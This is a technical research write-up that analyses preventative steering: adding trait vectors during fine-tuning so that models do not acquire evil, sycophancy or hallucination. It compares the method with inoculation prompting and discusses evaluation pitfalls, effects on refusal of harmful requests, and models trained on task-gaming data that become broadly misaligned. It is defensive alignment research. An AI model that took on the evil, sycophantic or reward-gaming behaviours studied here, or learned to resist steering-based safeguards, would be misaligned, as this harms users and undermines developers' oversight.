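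Another arm applies the trait vector while the model trains on clean data. Clean data doesn't teach the model an unwanted trait, so this arm shows what the steering does by itself. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi did this with ordinary medical answers. Scores for evil stayed near zero, scores for sycophancy and hallucination fell from low levels to about zero, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

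### What each contrast supports

Every arm needs evaluations with the trait vector off, with it added at the training coefficient, and with the same amount subtracted. A model trained with a random vector also needs an evaluation with that vector on. The starting model and the undefended model need all three trait-vector evaluations because adding the vector changes their behaviour too.

| Contrast | What it supports about the weights | What it leaves open |
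|---|---|---|
| Undefended, off, against starting model, off | Training on these data taught the weights the trait | Whether the trait lies along the vector |
| Trained with trait vector, off, against undefended, off | Steering changed what the weights learned | Whether they learned less of the trait, learned to offset the vector, or learned to show the trait only when the vector is on |
| Trained with trait vector, off, against trained with random vector, off | The direction of the vector matters, beyond the disturbance it causes | Which part of the direction matters, since the vector may also carry tone or length |
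| Trained with trait vector, off, against trained with another trait's vector, off | Protection depends on which trait the vector represents | How to read a partial effect, since related traits can overlap |
| Positive against negative coefficient in training, both off | The weights shift against whatever the vector supplies, if the two arms move in opposite directions | Whether the shift accounts for all of the protection |
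| Same trained weights, on against off | How much these weights' behaviour depends on the vector | Whether training created the dependence; the undefended model's gap is the baseline |
| Same trained weights, off against subtracted | Whether the trait that remains responds to this vector | Whether the model is less evil or only less coherent |
| Trained with trait vector, on, against undefended, off | Nothing about the weights alone; it describes weights and vector together | What the weights do without the vector |
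| Trained with trait vector, off, against undefended, subtracted | Nothing about the mechanism; it compares two defences a developer could use | Which defence is better at equal strength, unless someone has matched them |

The second row isolates the effect of steering on learning, because the two models differ only in their training and neither is steered during the test. It is the main comparison for anyone who plans to deploy the model without the vector. It does not show what causes the effect, because a low score is consistent with all three explanations in the last column.

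The next-to-last row is the easiest to misread. In the one-number model, every steered run ends at the same position with its vector on, whatever the weights learned. So if a preventatively steered model still shows the trait with the vector on, that doesn't show that the defence failed. Good behaviour with the vector on doesn't show that the weights are safe either, because the developer will deploy them without it.

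### Matching two methods by side cost

A comparison between two defences also depends on the strength of each. The coefficient sets the strength of steering, while the number of prompts in the bank sets the strength of Grant and colleagues' version of inoculation prompting, which protects less as the bank grows. If they had picked one setting of each method arbitrarily, either method could have looked better.

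They therefore matched the methods by how much each one reduced harmless learning. They converted every answer in the malicious data to capital letters, so that the same examples taught both malice and a harmless habit. A defence that targets only malice would still let the model learn to write in capitals. A program, rather than the judge model, calculated the percentage of letters in capitals.

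On questions the researchers had reserved for this purpose, the undefended model wrote 99.4% of its letters in capitals. They took the smallest prompt bank that kept at least half that rate. It had three prompts and gave 54.8%, whereas two prompts gave only 3.6%. They then chose a steering coefficient of c = 2 because its rate, 50.8%, was the closest to that of the three-prompt bank. The neighbouring coefficients, 1.5 and 2.5, gave 79.4% and 29.7%. At the matched settings, the evil score was 31.5 with prompting and 37.5 with steering, compared with 91.9 for the undefended model.

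Even at c = 2, then, steering blocked about half of a harmless lesson along with much of the harmful one. The wider sweep shows how the trade-off changes. These figures are from the 20 questions that Grant and colleagues use for their main results:

| Defence | Letters in capitals | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 93.2 |
| Prompting, 10 prompts | 97.3% | 81.4 |
| Steering, c = 1 | 96.5% | 61.1 |
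| Prompting, 5 prompts | 82.2% | 61.5 |
| Steering, c = 1.5 | 80.5% | 45.7 |
| Prompting, 3 prompts | 50.1% | 32.7 |
| Steering, c = 2 | 57.9% | 32.5 |
| Steering, c = 9 | 11.0% | 1.4 |
| Prompting, 1 prompt | 2.4% | 1.8 |

Comparing one prompt with steering at c = 2 would make prompting look far better, with an evil score of 1.8 for prompting and 32.5 for steering. Comparing three prompts with steering at c = 9 would reverse the result, with 32.7 for prompting and 1.4 for steering. Neither comparison is informative, because in each case the stronger defence also blocks most of the capitals.

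Grant and colleagues describe the two trade-offs as similar, but steering seems to do better at the gentler settings. At roughly 80% capitals, the evil score is 45.7 with steering and 61.5 with prompting. This gap comes from one run of each method and might not hold up, but it would not be visible at all if they had compared only the matched pair instead of sweeping both methods.

The match is approximate, since prompting preserved slightly more capitals than steering on the reserved questions and slightly fewer on the main ones. It also depends on the training recipe. When the researchers computed the loss on response tokens only, the rate of capitals with the three-prompt bank was 75.1% instead of 54.8%, so a new recipe needs a new calibration.

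The test does not work for some traits. With the pirate data, inoculation prompts blocked the capitals at every bank size, so no setting preserved half of them. The optimism data had only 1,000 examples, and the undefended model barely learned the capitals from them, which left nothing to preserve. In these cases Grant and colleagues used three prompts and c = 2 instead, so comparisons between the two methods are weaker. They found matching settings for hallucination, two prompts and c = 9, but on the main questions prompting preserved 40.5% of the capitals and steering preserved 64.9%.

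### A comparison that could not be matched

In November 2026, Tang and colleagues audited how preventative steering affects a model's safety, and included inference-time steering as a second method. They subtract the vector from the original chat model, not a fine-tuned one, so the two methods start from very different levels of the trait.

The original models' trait levels were between 4% and 34%, and fine-tuning on the trait data raised them to between 89% and 100%. Inference-time steering brought the original models below 6%. Preventative steering at its highest coefficient, 3, left the trained models between 27.9% and 94.6%, depending on the trait and the model. Inference-time steering ended at lower trait levels, but it also started from models that showed little of the trait. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the inference-time sweep never reaches the range of the fine-tuned models,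 so they could not match the two methods on trait level.

A developer with a model to fine-tune needs to know whether to steer during training or afterwards. Answering that requires subtracting the vector from the undefended model. The audit also ran its safety benchmarks only on the preventatively steered models, so it cannot show which method has the larger effect on safety. Its safety results for preventative steering do not depend on comparing the two methods, because they come from models trained on the same data at different coefficients.

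Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi make the comparison a developer would need in their experiment on teaching a model new facts. They apply both methods to the same fine-tuning task and raise each coefficient until hallucination is back to the original model's level, a score of about 20. This takes c = 2.0 at inference and c = 1.25 in training. They then compare what each method costs:

| Model | Accuracy on the new facts |
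|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 93% |
| Fine-tuned, vector subtracted at inference | 37% |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 79% |

One approach is to compare side effects at the same trait level. Grant and colleagues instead hold the side effects roughly equal and compare the trait. Either approach works. In a test of the first kind, on one model and one dataset, when hallucination was equal, preventative steering preserved far more of what the training was meant to teach.

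### Seeds and questions

Training runs with the same settings can give different results, because the order of the examples and the starting values of the adapter are random. Tang and colleagues have one run for each point in their sweeps, and most of Grant and colleagues' comparisons also use one run per setting. When Grant and colleagues repeated six runs from one experiment, every response was identical because they had fixed the random seeds. This confirms that their code is reproducible, but it doesn't show how much the scores would vary with other seeds.

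Some of their control runs give a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. During preventative steering at c = 2, they altered the gradient along a random direction in three different ways, which should make little difference. The evil scores were 20.8, 27.8 and 31.0, compared with 23.6 for the unaltered gradient. The alterations may have caused part of this spread. Still, a difference of five or ten points between two single runs in this middle range is weak evidence that one setting is better. The difference between 33.3 and 91.7 is too large for this spread to explain.

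Seeds can also vary along with the variable under study. In another experiment, Grant and colleagues compared models trained on evil data for 439, 146 and 100 steps, but the 146-step and 100-step runs also used different seeds. They note that they therefore can't attribute the differences to the amount of training alone.

More answers per question do not make up for too few questions. If a test has k questions with m answers each, and answers to the same question have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean score is

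(σ²/km) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where σ² is the variance of a single rating. Take a correlation of 0.5, which is an invented figure. With 20 questions and 10 answers to each, the 200 responses are then worth about 36 independent ones, and a standard error of 2.0 that ignores the correlation should be about 4.7. With eight questions and 100 answers to each, 800 responses are worth only about 16.

A widely used test for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model misbehave much more broadly, has only eight questions. This matters most when the undefended model rarely misbehaves. If 1.5% of its answers are misaligned, all of them could come from one question on which it misbehaves 12% of the time. A defended model that scores 0% may have changed its behaviour only on that question. The eight questions may also be unusually good at provoking misbehaviour, since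 the researchers who introduced them found a rate about two-thirds lower on a second set they had fixed in advance.

Every arm should answer the same questions, so that the analysis can compare two models question by question and cancel out differences in difficulty. Grant and colleagues do this for the moderately evil model, with a paired test over the 20 questions. The 4.8-point effect of the single prompts has a p-value of 0.019, while the three-prompt bank's difference of 0.4 points has a p-value of 0.87. Because the paired test treats the question as the unit, it does not cover variation between training runs. Measuring that variation requires more seeds. A run on the malicious data takes about 15 minutes on one H100 GPU, so three seeds for each of the five trained arms would take under four hours.

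## Reading the result with steering removed

A developer who uses preventative steering deploys the model without the vector, so the score with the vector off matters most in practice. That score means little without two others, the starting model's and the undefended model's. Grant and colleagues give all three for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and their most malicious data:

| Model | Evil score, vector off |
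|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.0 |
| Undefended model | 91.7 |
| Steered in training, c = 1 | 63.3 |
| Steered in training, c = 1.5 | 44.5 |
| Steered in training, c = 2 | 33.3 |
| Steered in training, c = 9 | 2.8 |

Steering during training clearly protects the model from the trait here, but keeping out the last of the trait takes much stronger steering. Raising the coefficient from 0 to 2 lowers the score by 58.4 points, and raising it from 2 to 9 lowers it by another 30.5, to 2.8. However, the calibration runs showed that c = 9 also blocks most of a harmless habit.

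The protection depends on the vector's direction. At c = 2, a random vector of the same length left the model with 98% of the undefended score, and a sycophancy vector rescaled to that length left it with 95%.

The result also depends on the data. On a milder set of examples, where the advice is manipulative but less openly cruel, the undefended model scored 34.3 and the model steered at c = 2 during training scored 1.3. A developer who tuned the coefficient on the milder set would think the problem was solved, but the same coefficient would leave about a third of the trait in place on the harsher set.

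### Inside a score of 33

Scores varied widely around the mean of 33.3. Of the 200 responses Grant and colleagues sampled from this model, 30% scored 50 or more.

They also print several answers to one question, about how the model would handle conflicts between groups of people. They chose this question because the defended models' answers varied so much. One answer from the steered model talks about power dynamics and respecting different perspectives, and the judge scored it 0 for evil. Another recommends solutions that favour the majority group, and scored 44. A third advises targeting the most vulnerable group first and using psychological warfare, and scored 90. All three came from the same weights and prompt, and differed only because of random sampling. Few developers would release this model, even though its overall score is far below the undefended model's.

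The choice of judge matters more for a model with a middling score than for one near 0 or 100. When Llama-3.3-70B rescored the evil runs, its average for a model was typically 8.3 points above GPT-4.1-mini's, but the difference reached 31.9 points for models with middling scores. The two judges agree on which models are worse, but much less on how bad a half-protected model is, so the estimate that steering removed about two-thirds of the trait depends partly on the use of GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

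Incoherence does not explain the lower score. The steered model's coherence was 86.0, compared with about 91 for the undefended model. But when Grant and colleagues dropped every response with coherence below 85, no model's score in their main comparison changed by more than 5.8 points.

### Other traits and other models

The next table extends the comparison to six more traits on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and to evil on three other models. The last column is the fall from the undefended score as a share of what the undefended model had acquired:

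share prevented = (undefended − steered in training) / (undefended − starting)

| Trait and model | c | Starting | Undefended | Steered in training | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 1.6 | 94.2 | 37.1 | 62% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 20.4 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 17% |
| Pirate speech, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Answering in Spanish, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 1.2 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 102% |
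| Writing in capitals, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Optimism, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 67.5 | 193% |
| Evil, Qwen3-4B | 2 | 0.0 | 90.4 | 42.2 | 53% |
| Evil, Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 0.2 | 92.6 | 62.5 | 33% |
| Evil, Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 0.0 | 90.9 | 55.8 | 39% |

The coefficients differ because Grant and colleagues calibrated them separately for each model where they could, so the rows do not compare models at the same steering strength. Raising c to 9 lowered the evil scores of the three other models to 12.7, 22.8 and 23.1, in the order of the table, but all three remained above the main model's 2.8.

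The optimism result shows why the table must include the original model's score. Steering lowered the trained model's score from 88.7 to 67.5, about 10 points below the original model's 77.7. Without the original score, this drop would look like a weak defence, similar in size to several others.

Steering kept out the three style habits completely, but only part of the character traits and very little of the hallucination. The style habits may be easier to block because their training data are the model's own answers to harmless questions, changed only in style, so a single direction may cover most of what there is to learn. Hallucination may involve several directions. Steering also had little effect on hallucination in a second model, Qwen3-4B, where the score was 99.2 with no defense, 98.5 with steering at c = 3, and 99.4 with a random vector.

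Steering does still work on hallucination in some setups. In the new-facts experiment, steering all layers brought hallucination back to its starting level, although the training data there were true statements rather than fabrications. Tang and colleagues, who steered layer 16 for this trait, got Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct down to 77.3 at c = 3, lower than Grant and colleagues got at layer 20 with three times the coefficient. For sycophancy, both teams steered layer 20, but Grant and colleagues' model scored lower, at 37.1 with c = 2, than Tang and colleagues' did, at 59.8 with c = 3. Some part of the training recipe other than the layer and coefficient must matter, so a coefficient from one paper is at best a starting point for the next.

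Riché and colleagues tested preventative steering in nine set-ups, as a baseline for their own method. They tried coefficients of 1 and 5 and kept 5 because it worked better. In the set-ups that test for emergent misalignment, they also tried vectors from three prompts and reported the one with the highest score. Picking the best of several results usually overstates a method's performance. Here it favours the baseline, which makes the comparison with their own method more cautious, but a developer who has to choose one vector in advance should expect somewhat weaker results from preventative steering.

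### Models that already have the trait

The name "preventative steering" suggests that the vector must be there before the model learns the trait. Grant and colleagues' results do not fit that. When the already evil model trained again on the same examples, it ended close to the original model's score at each coefficient:

| Coefficient in the training run | Model started at 0.0 | Model started at 91.7 |
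|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 91.7 | 91.4 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 30.4 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

At c = 2, the reduction was 61.0 points, compared with 58.4 points prevented in the original model. The gap was never more than 2.8 points.

The milder data give the same result from other starting points. A model that began at 34.3 ended at 2.1 with steering at c = 2, and at 30.3 without it. Two more models with shorter first rounds of training began at 41.3 and 35.0 and ended at 1.7 and 2.1. The original model ended at 1.3 when trained on the milder data with the same vector.

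So in these runs, the data and the coefficient determine where the model ends up, and the starting point hardly matters, as the compensation model predicts. The path during training also fits this prediction. Grant and colleagues scored the original model every 50 steps as it trained at c = 2. Its evil score plateaued early, whereas under inoculation prompting the score climbed gradually.

If the unsteered score is too high, more passes through the same data with the same vector are unlikely to lower it, and the developer needs a larger coefficient or a better vector. A developer who discovers the trait in a finished model can still use the method if the data that caused it are available to train on again. Training without steering also settles at a particular score, about 91, so later fine-tuning on similar data without the vector should move a protected model back toward that score.

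The two starting points do not always lead to matching results. When Grant and colleagues computed the loss on response tokens only, steering at c = 2 left the original model at 33.9 and the already evil model at 44.2. Some of that 10-point gap could be ordinary variation between runs, but it is much wider than 2.8 points. Pirate speech and capitals also end higher in models that start with the habit. Hallucination is the only one of the seven traits that steering did not lower in a model that already had it.

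The optimism results also bear on the question of endpoints. Training with steering led to an optimism score of 67.5 when it started from the original model and 72.1 when it started from a model already trained to be more optimistic. Both scores are below the original model's 77.7, even though every training example was optimistic.

### Steering when there is nothing to prevent

If steering only kept a model from learning a trait, it would have no effect when the training data don't teach that trait. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* tests this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three kinds of medical data: answers with mistakes, sound answers, and answers the model wrote itself. Training on the answers with mistakes makes the model more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucinate. Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi trained on each kind of data without the steering vector and with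 it added at every layer, using a range of coefficients.

The fall in sycophancy and hallucination to about zero, already mentioned for the sound answers, also appeared with the self-written ones.

Training on the model's own answers is the cleaner test. A model already assigns roughly the right probability to its own answers, so ordinary training on them changes almost nothing. The change in scores must therefore have come from the vector, presumably because the weights learned to offset it.

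The evil score did not change in this experiment, but it could hardly have fallen, because the original model already scored close to zero and the scale stops at zero. A model that steering had pushed well past its starting point would get the same 0 as one that steering had left unchanged. A developer therefore cannot use an unsteered evil score near zero to judge whether the coefficient was right or much too large. Traits with higher starting scores, such as optimism and hallucination, can show when the coefficient is too large.

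A lower score than the original model's can be a problem if the model has become worse at something else, even for a trait like sycophancy, where lower seems better. Chen and Arditi conclude that steering is unlikely to harm performance on clean data, "at least as measured by MMLU," but a model can do well on a multiple-choice test while getting worse at things the test doesn't cover. For example, a model can avoid making things up by declining to answer whenever it is slightly unsure. That would lower its hallucination score, perhaps without lowering its score on a test that always offers four options, but a user asking open questions would notice the change at once.

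### Side effects on refusals

Tang and colleagues looked for this kind of hidden change. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, with steering coefficients from 0 to 3, and tested each trained model on harmful requests with the vector off. Their main measure is the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. A classifier decides whether the model complied with each request, so a lower rate means a safer model.

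Steering against hallucination had a large effect on it:

| Model | Attack success, c = 0 | Attack success, c = 3 | Hallucination score, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

The hallucination scores had started between 89 and 100, so the vector changed refusals far more than the trait it was meant to change. Most of the change in refusals had occurred by c = 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96 on all three models. A developer who looked only at the trait score at that point would conclude that steering had not changed the weights. Coherence and MMLU would not have alerted the developer either, since coherence stayed flat or rose slightly and MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within each sweep.

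Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers seems to damage refusals by itself. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 72% of the HarmBench requests after training on hallucinated answers but only 20% after training on sycophantic ones. The figures were 61% and 8% for Llama, and 91% and 48% for the 14B model. Steering at c = 3 may mostly undo that damage, which would explain part of its effect.

Tang and colleagues ran the safety benchmarks only on the fine-tuned models. Without the original models' attack success rates, we can't tell whether steering preserved their refusals or made them refuse more than before. If the original Qwen2.5-7B complied with about 4% of the requests, steering preserved its refusals, but a rate of 20% would mean that steering made it refuse more, and some of the new refusals might be of harmless requests. XSTest, another of their benchmarks, was designed to detect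 such exaggerated caution, but they report only how often the models complied with its unsafe prompts.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), which studies steering during generation, offers one reason why a hallucination vector would affect refusals. Steering vectors overlap with the part of the activation space that governs refusal. Depending on the behaviour they targeted, the vectors raised attack success by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%. Such an overlap is plausible for hallucination, because when someone asks about a thing that does not exist, an honest model often declines to answer while a hallucinating model complies. A vector that runs from the first kind of answer to the second may carry a general readiness to comply. If the weights learn to offset it, the deployed model would be more inclined to decline requests, including harmful ones. No published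 work has tested this explanation on preventatively steered models.

Steering restored refusals unevenly. On Llama, attack success fell to a low of 14.5% at c = 2.25, then rose again to 22.0%. On XSTest, compliance with unsafe prompts levelled off at roughly 25–30% on Qwen2.5-7B and 37–43% on the 14B model, even at coefficients where attack success on HarmBench was close to zero.

Steering against sycophancy gave mixed results. On Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench attack success fell from 20% to 14%, while compliance with the unsafe XSTest prompts rose slightly. On Llama, HarmBench attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while XSTest compliance fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On the 14B model, HarmBench attack success was unchanged at 48% and StrongREJECT, a third benchmark, fell from 67% to 61%, but XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%.

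Each of these points comes from a single training run and has no confidence interval. Changes of a few percentage points, like those on Llama, could easily be noise, and so could the late rise in Llama's hallucination sweep. The falls of 39 to 85 points under hallucination steering are too large and too consistent across models to be noise. The 17-point rise on the 14B model is harder to judge. A developer would most want to see this result repeated, because the steered model became less safe on a measure that someone looking only at its trait score would have had no reason to check.

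### From behaviour back to the weights

A low unsteered score is direct evidence of how the model behaves on the test prompts, but much weaker evidence of what the weights contain.

One limit is the number of questions. Suppose a model shows a trait every time on 14% of the questions that someone might reasonably ask, and never on the rest. A random draw of 20 questions would miss all of the bad ones with probability

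(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

so about one test in twenty would give this model a perfect score. Grant and colleagues' questions are better than a random draw for this purpose, because the trait has a good chance to appear in them, but they still cover only the situations that someone thought of.

The score also depends on the system prompt. Grant and colleagues trained and tested their main models with the same one, "You are an LLM chatbot." When they replaced it at evaluation with Qwen's default system prompt, the evil score of the model steered at c = 2 fell from 33.3 to 4.8, while the undefended model's score fell by only 6.7 points. The steered model's weights were the same in both tests, so the 28.5-point difference cannot come from how much of the trait they contain. If the researchers had tested with only the default prompt, steering at c = 2 would have looked like an almost complete defence.

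Research on inoculation prompting gives a reason to worry about untested prompts. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied models that misbehave again when a test prompt contains cues from training. They found that a prompt can have this effect without reading like the inoculation prompt, and that similar activation states predict it better than similar wording. A developer therefore can't find all the risky prompts by searching for similar wording. These models were trained with prompts, not vectors, so the finding may not carry over. But a steering vector sets an activation state directly, and an ordinary prompt could conceivably produce a similar state.

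A useful standard is whether the trained model shows the trait more readily than the original does when both get the same prompt or the same vector. Requiring the trait to be absent from the weights would be too strict, because the original model's weights already contained it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 0.0 for evil before any fine-tuning, yet it wrote the evil answers used to build its trait vector when a system prompt told it to be an evil assistant.

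## Turning steering on at evaluation

Researchers switch steering on in a trained model for three different reasons, and the results mean different things.

| Operation | Which weights | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the training vector | Weights trained with that vector | How the weights behave in the condition they were trained for |
| Subtracting a trait vector | Usually weights that have already learned the trait | Whether the trait responds to the vector, and what suppressing it costs |
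| Keeping one intervention on throughout | Weights trained alongside the intervention, or never trained at all | How well the complete system works |

Only the first operation tests the compensation account of preventative steering directly.

### What restoring the vector should do

If the weights learned to offset the vector, the trait should return when a researcher adds the vector back, because the optimizer fitted the weights to the malicious examples with the vector in place. Grant and colleagues' gradient measurements during training also suggest this.

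A returning trait is weak evidence by itself, though, because a working trait vector brings out the trait in any model, including one nobody has fine-tuned. The useful comparison is with the starting model under the same vector. Take the one-number model and Grant and colleagues' malicious data, where the best fit was about 0.75 of the evil vector and training used c = 2. The predicted positions along the vector are:

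| Model | Vector off | Vector on, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 2 |
| Undefended model | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Preventatively steered at c = 2 | −1.25 | 0.75 |

With the vector restored, the preventatively steered model scores exactly the same as the undefended model does without it, so the trait has returned. But it still scores 1.25 below the starting model with the same vector, and the gap was also 1.25 with the vector off. If the model had instead learned to show the trait only when the vector is present, it would look harmless with the vector off and could score above the starting model with it on.

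These numbers are positions, not trait scores, and the one-number model has already predicted unsteered scores that were too low. The order of the three models is therefore more useful than the numbers.

Bhalla and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, give a way to connect positions to behaviour. A prompt and a steering vector each add a separate amount to the log-odds that a concept shapes the output:

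log-odds = b + e + γc

Here b is the model's own tendency, e is the evidence from the prompt, c is the coefficient and γ is how strongly the model responds to the vector. Probability is an S-shaped function of log-odds, so the same vector can barely change the probability of a behavior when it starts near zero but change it a lot when it starts near one half. Fine-tuning could change b, γ or both, and a test that restores the vector at a single coefficient cannot show which.

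### Restoring the vector and restoring the prompt

Researchers compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting on four kinds of training data. At evaluation, they restored the prompt for all four kinds and the steering vector for two. They averaged their main results over three training seeds.

| Training data | Model | Unwanted trait | Restored at evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems answered in a mix of two or three languages | Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | Answering in one of the languages | Inoculation prompt |
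| Maths answers that agree with a user who is right | Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreeing with a user who is wrong | Inoculation prompt |
| About 6,000 trivia questions with deliberately false answers | Qwen3-32B | Broad misalignment | Inoculation prompt, evil vector, prompts used to extract the vector |
| About 1,000 examples of gaming a task's scoring | Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | Broad misalignment | Inoculation prompt, evil vector, prompts used to extract the vector |

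When neither the steering nor the prompt was restored at evaluation, steering did at least as well as prompting in most of these tests. The steered model answered in Spanish less often than the model trained with the best of six prompting set-ups, and both methods removed all measured misalignment from the trivia and scoring models. A vector extracted from prompts close to the task suppressed sycophancy almost completely, but one extracted from more general prompts did worse than inoculation prompting.

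When the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, the steered models showed less of the trait than the inoculated ones on the language, sycophancy and trivia data. On the scoring data the two were about equal, but the prompt brought out little misalignment there anyway. The inoculated model with its prompt restored was less misaligned than the undefended baseline.

Part of this advantage is built into the test. The inoculation prompt appeared in the inoculated model's training but not in the steered model's, for which the matching cue is its vector. The result is still of practical interest because a user can type a prompt but can't normally add a vector to the activations.

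The extraction prompts, which are system prompts written to elicit evil behaviour, are a harder test for the steered models. The evil vector came from the activations these prompts produce, so they should push the model in roughly the direction used for steering in training. The steered models were still less misaligned on average than the inoculated ones under these prompts too, on both the trivia and the scoring data.

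Restoring the evil vector itself caused little misalignment, and on the scoring data it caused less than restoring the inoculation prompt did. The trait's failure to return is only weak evidence against compensation, because on the trivia data the vector also caused little misalignment in the original model and in the undefended one, which had learned the trait.

The undefended models' low scores make the problem worse. If compensation is right, restoring the vector should bring the steered model back to the undefended model's unsteered level, which was only 2.6% misaligned answers on the trivia data and 1.4% on the scoring data. With 100 answers to each of the eight test questions (an invented sample size), a complete return of the trait would produce about 21 misaligned answers out of 800 on the first and 11 on the second.

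The log-odds equation shows roughly how weak the vector must have been. If it had added 4 to the log-odds, the undefended trivia model would have gone from 2.6% to about 59% misaligned. Even doubling the odds would have taken it to about 5%. It is unclear why the same vector worked well as a defence in training. Grant and colleagues' pirate vector on Qwen3-4B was also weak but defended well. The direction may protect for reasons other than carrying the trait, or the test questions may give the trait little chance to appear.

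A reader of the comparison raised this puzzle and several other objections, including that the misalignment test had only eight questions. The reader also asked whether the researchers had extracted the vector once, from the original model, or again from each trained model. If fine-tuning rotates the direction that carries the trait, a vector from the original model may no longer match it.

The same reader pointed out that the prompt tests could fail to distinguish a loss of the trait from a loss of general ability. A model that has become worse at following instructions will also be worse at following an instruction to be evil. Similarly, a model that refuses more requests will look less misaligned under a malicious prompt, whatever it learned about malice. In the sycophancy tests, restoring the prompt changed the model's mathematical ability as well as its sycophancy. Testing with a harmless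 instruction of the same form, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, would help separate these effects.

Restoring the vector would be a much more powerful test on the language data. An undefended model trained on equal amounts of Spanish and French has plenty of Spanish to recover, and anyone can check which language an answer is in. The researchers restored only the prompt on this data.

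Their experiments with subtraction during training also provide evidence about compensation, and they need no vector at evaluation. If the weights compensate, subtracting a trait's vector in training should leave more of the trait. It did so for sycophancy, for misalignment from the scoring data, and for Spanish in the three-language version. Prompts asking the model not to show the trait did not have this effect. On the trivia data, subtracting the evil vector did not raise misalignment, which may again reflect a weak vector. In the two-language version, the write-up reports that subtracting the Spanish vector sharply raised French, although compensation predicts a rise in Spanish. Either the write-up names the wrong language or compensation fails in the simplest case.

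### When a model responds less to the vector

Bhalla and colleagues found more direct evidence that training can change how a model responds to its training vector. Their case differs from preventative steering in several ways, including the training method.

They use preference training. Each example has a prompt, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, and the model learns to favour the chosen one more than a frozen copy of the starting model does. The loss is

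−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the frozen copy, σ is the logistic function and β sets the scale. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the chosen response or lowers that of the rejected one.

Ordinary training on Dolci, a public dataset, made models comply with more harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues, who used this dataset, wanted to strengthen refusals instead. They computed a refusal vector from the starting model as the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on benign prompts, both taken at the last prompt token. During training they subtracted this vector while the model processed chosen responses, and left the frozen copy unsteered. When a chosen response is a refusal, subtracting the vector makes it less likely, so training has to shift the weights further toward refusing. This subtraction is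 the negative-coefficient case, used to strengthen a wanted behaviour.

They applied the vector to only a small share of the examples, between 1% and 10% on their smaller models. They chose these pairs by how much the two responses differed along the refusal direction.

After training, the researchers measured dose-response curves, which plot a model's refusal rate against the steering coefficient. They set aside 200 harmful and benign prompts from a bank of 1,000, generated answers at each coefficient, and used a separate classifier to label refusals. The models trained with the refusal vector responded less to it than the others did when steered toward compliance, the direction used in training.

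A weaker response could mean that refusal now lies along a different direction. To check, they extracted a new refusal vector from each trained model, using the other 800 prompts, and repeated the sweep. The new vectors were also less effective in the models trained this way, though the difference was smaller. So the change in direction seems to account for part of the loss, and the models also became harder to steer. Ordinary preference training, filtering out examples, and correcting the reward all left the response to steering largely intact.

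They attribute this to the data teaching compliance while the vector was meant to strengthen refusal. Because steering at a chosen layer fixes the pathway, "the model has an incentive to fight the intervention." Any weight change that weakens the vector's effect lowers the training loss, so gradient descent will tend to find it.

The one-number model can't represent a change in the vector's effect, because it only lets the weights add an offset, which leaves that effect at exactly s. In the log-odds equation, an offset changes b and moves the dose-response curve sideways, while a weaker response to the vector lowers γ and flattens the curve. The two can look alike over a limited range of coefficients, because a model that has learned to refuse much more readily also needs a larger coefficient before it complies, even if γ is unchanged.

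Bhalla and colleagues then tried a variant they call "explain away", which steers on the rejected responses. In many of the pairs that cause the trouble, the rejected response is a refusal, so training lowers the probability of refusing. The vector is meant to produce that drop instead of the weights. Their main text describes the steering as positive, toward refusal, but their results list a coefficient of −10. The negative sign makes more sense given the loss, because subtracting the refusal vector immediately makes the rejected refusal less likely, which lowers the loss on that pair and leaves less for the weights to learn. This is preventative steering applied to preference training, with compliance as the trait the vector supplies.

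The variant preserved the response to the refusal vector, and on the largest model it also gave better behaviour with steering off. These are the rates of harmful responses for a 70-billion-parameter model called Tulu 3:

| Training | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.4% |
| Ordinary preference training | 19.7% |
| Vector on chosen responses | 17.9% |
| Vector on rejected responses ("explain away") | 8.8% |
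| Reward correction | 0.3% |

The two steered runs used the same coefficient and steered the same share of examples, 5%, so most of the difference between their results came from the choice of responses. Steering on chosen responses did better on Llama-3.1-8B, where it cut harmful responses from 21.7% to 5.9%. However, it also reduced compliance with benign requests from 98.8% to 82.0%.

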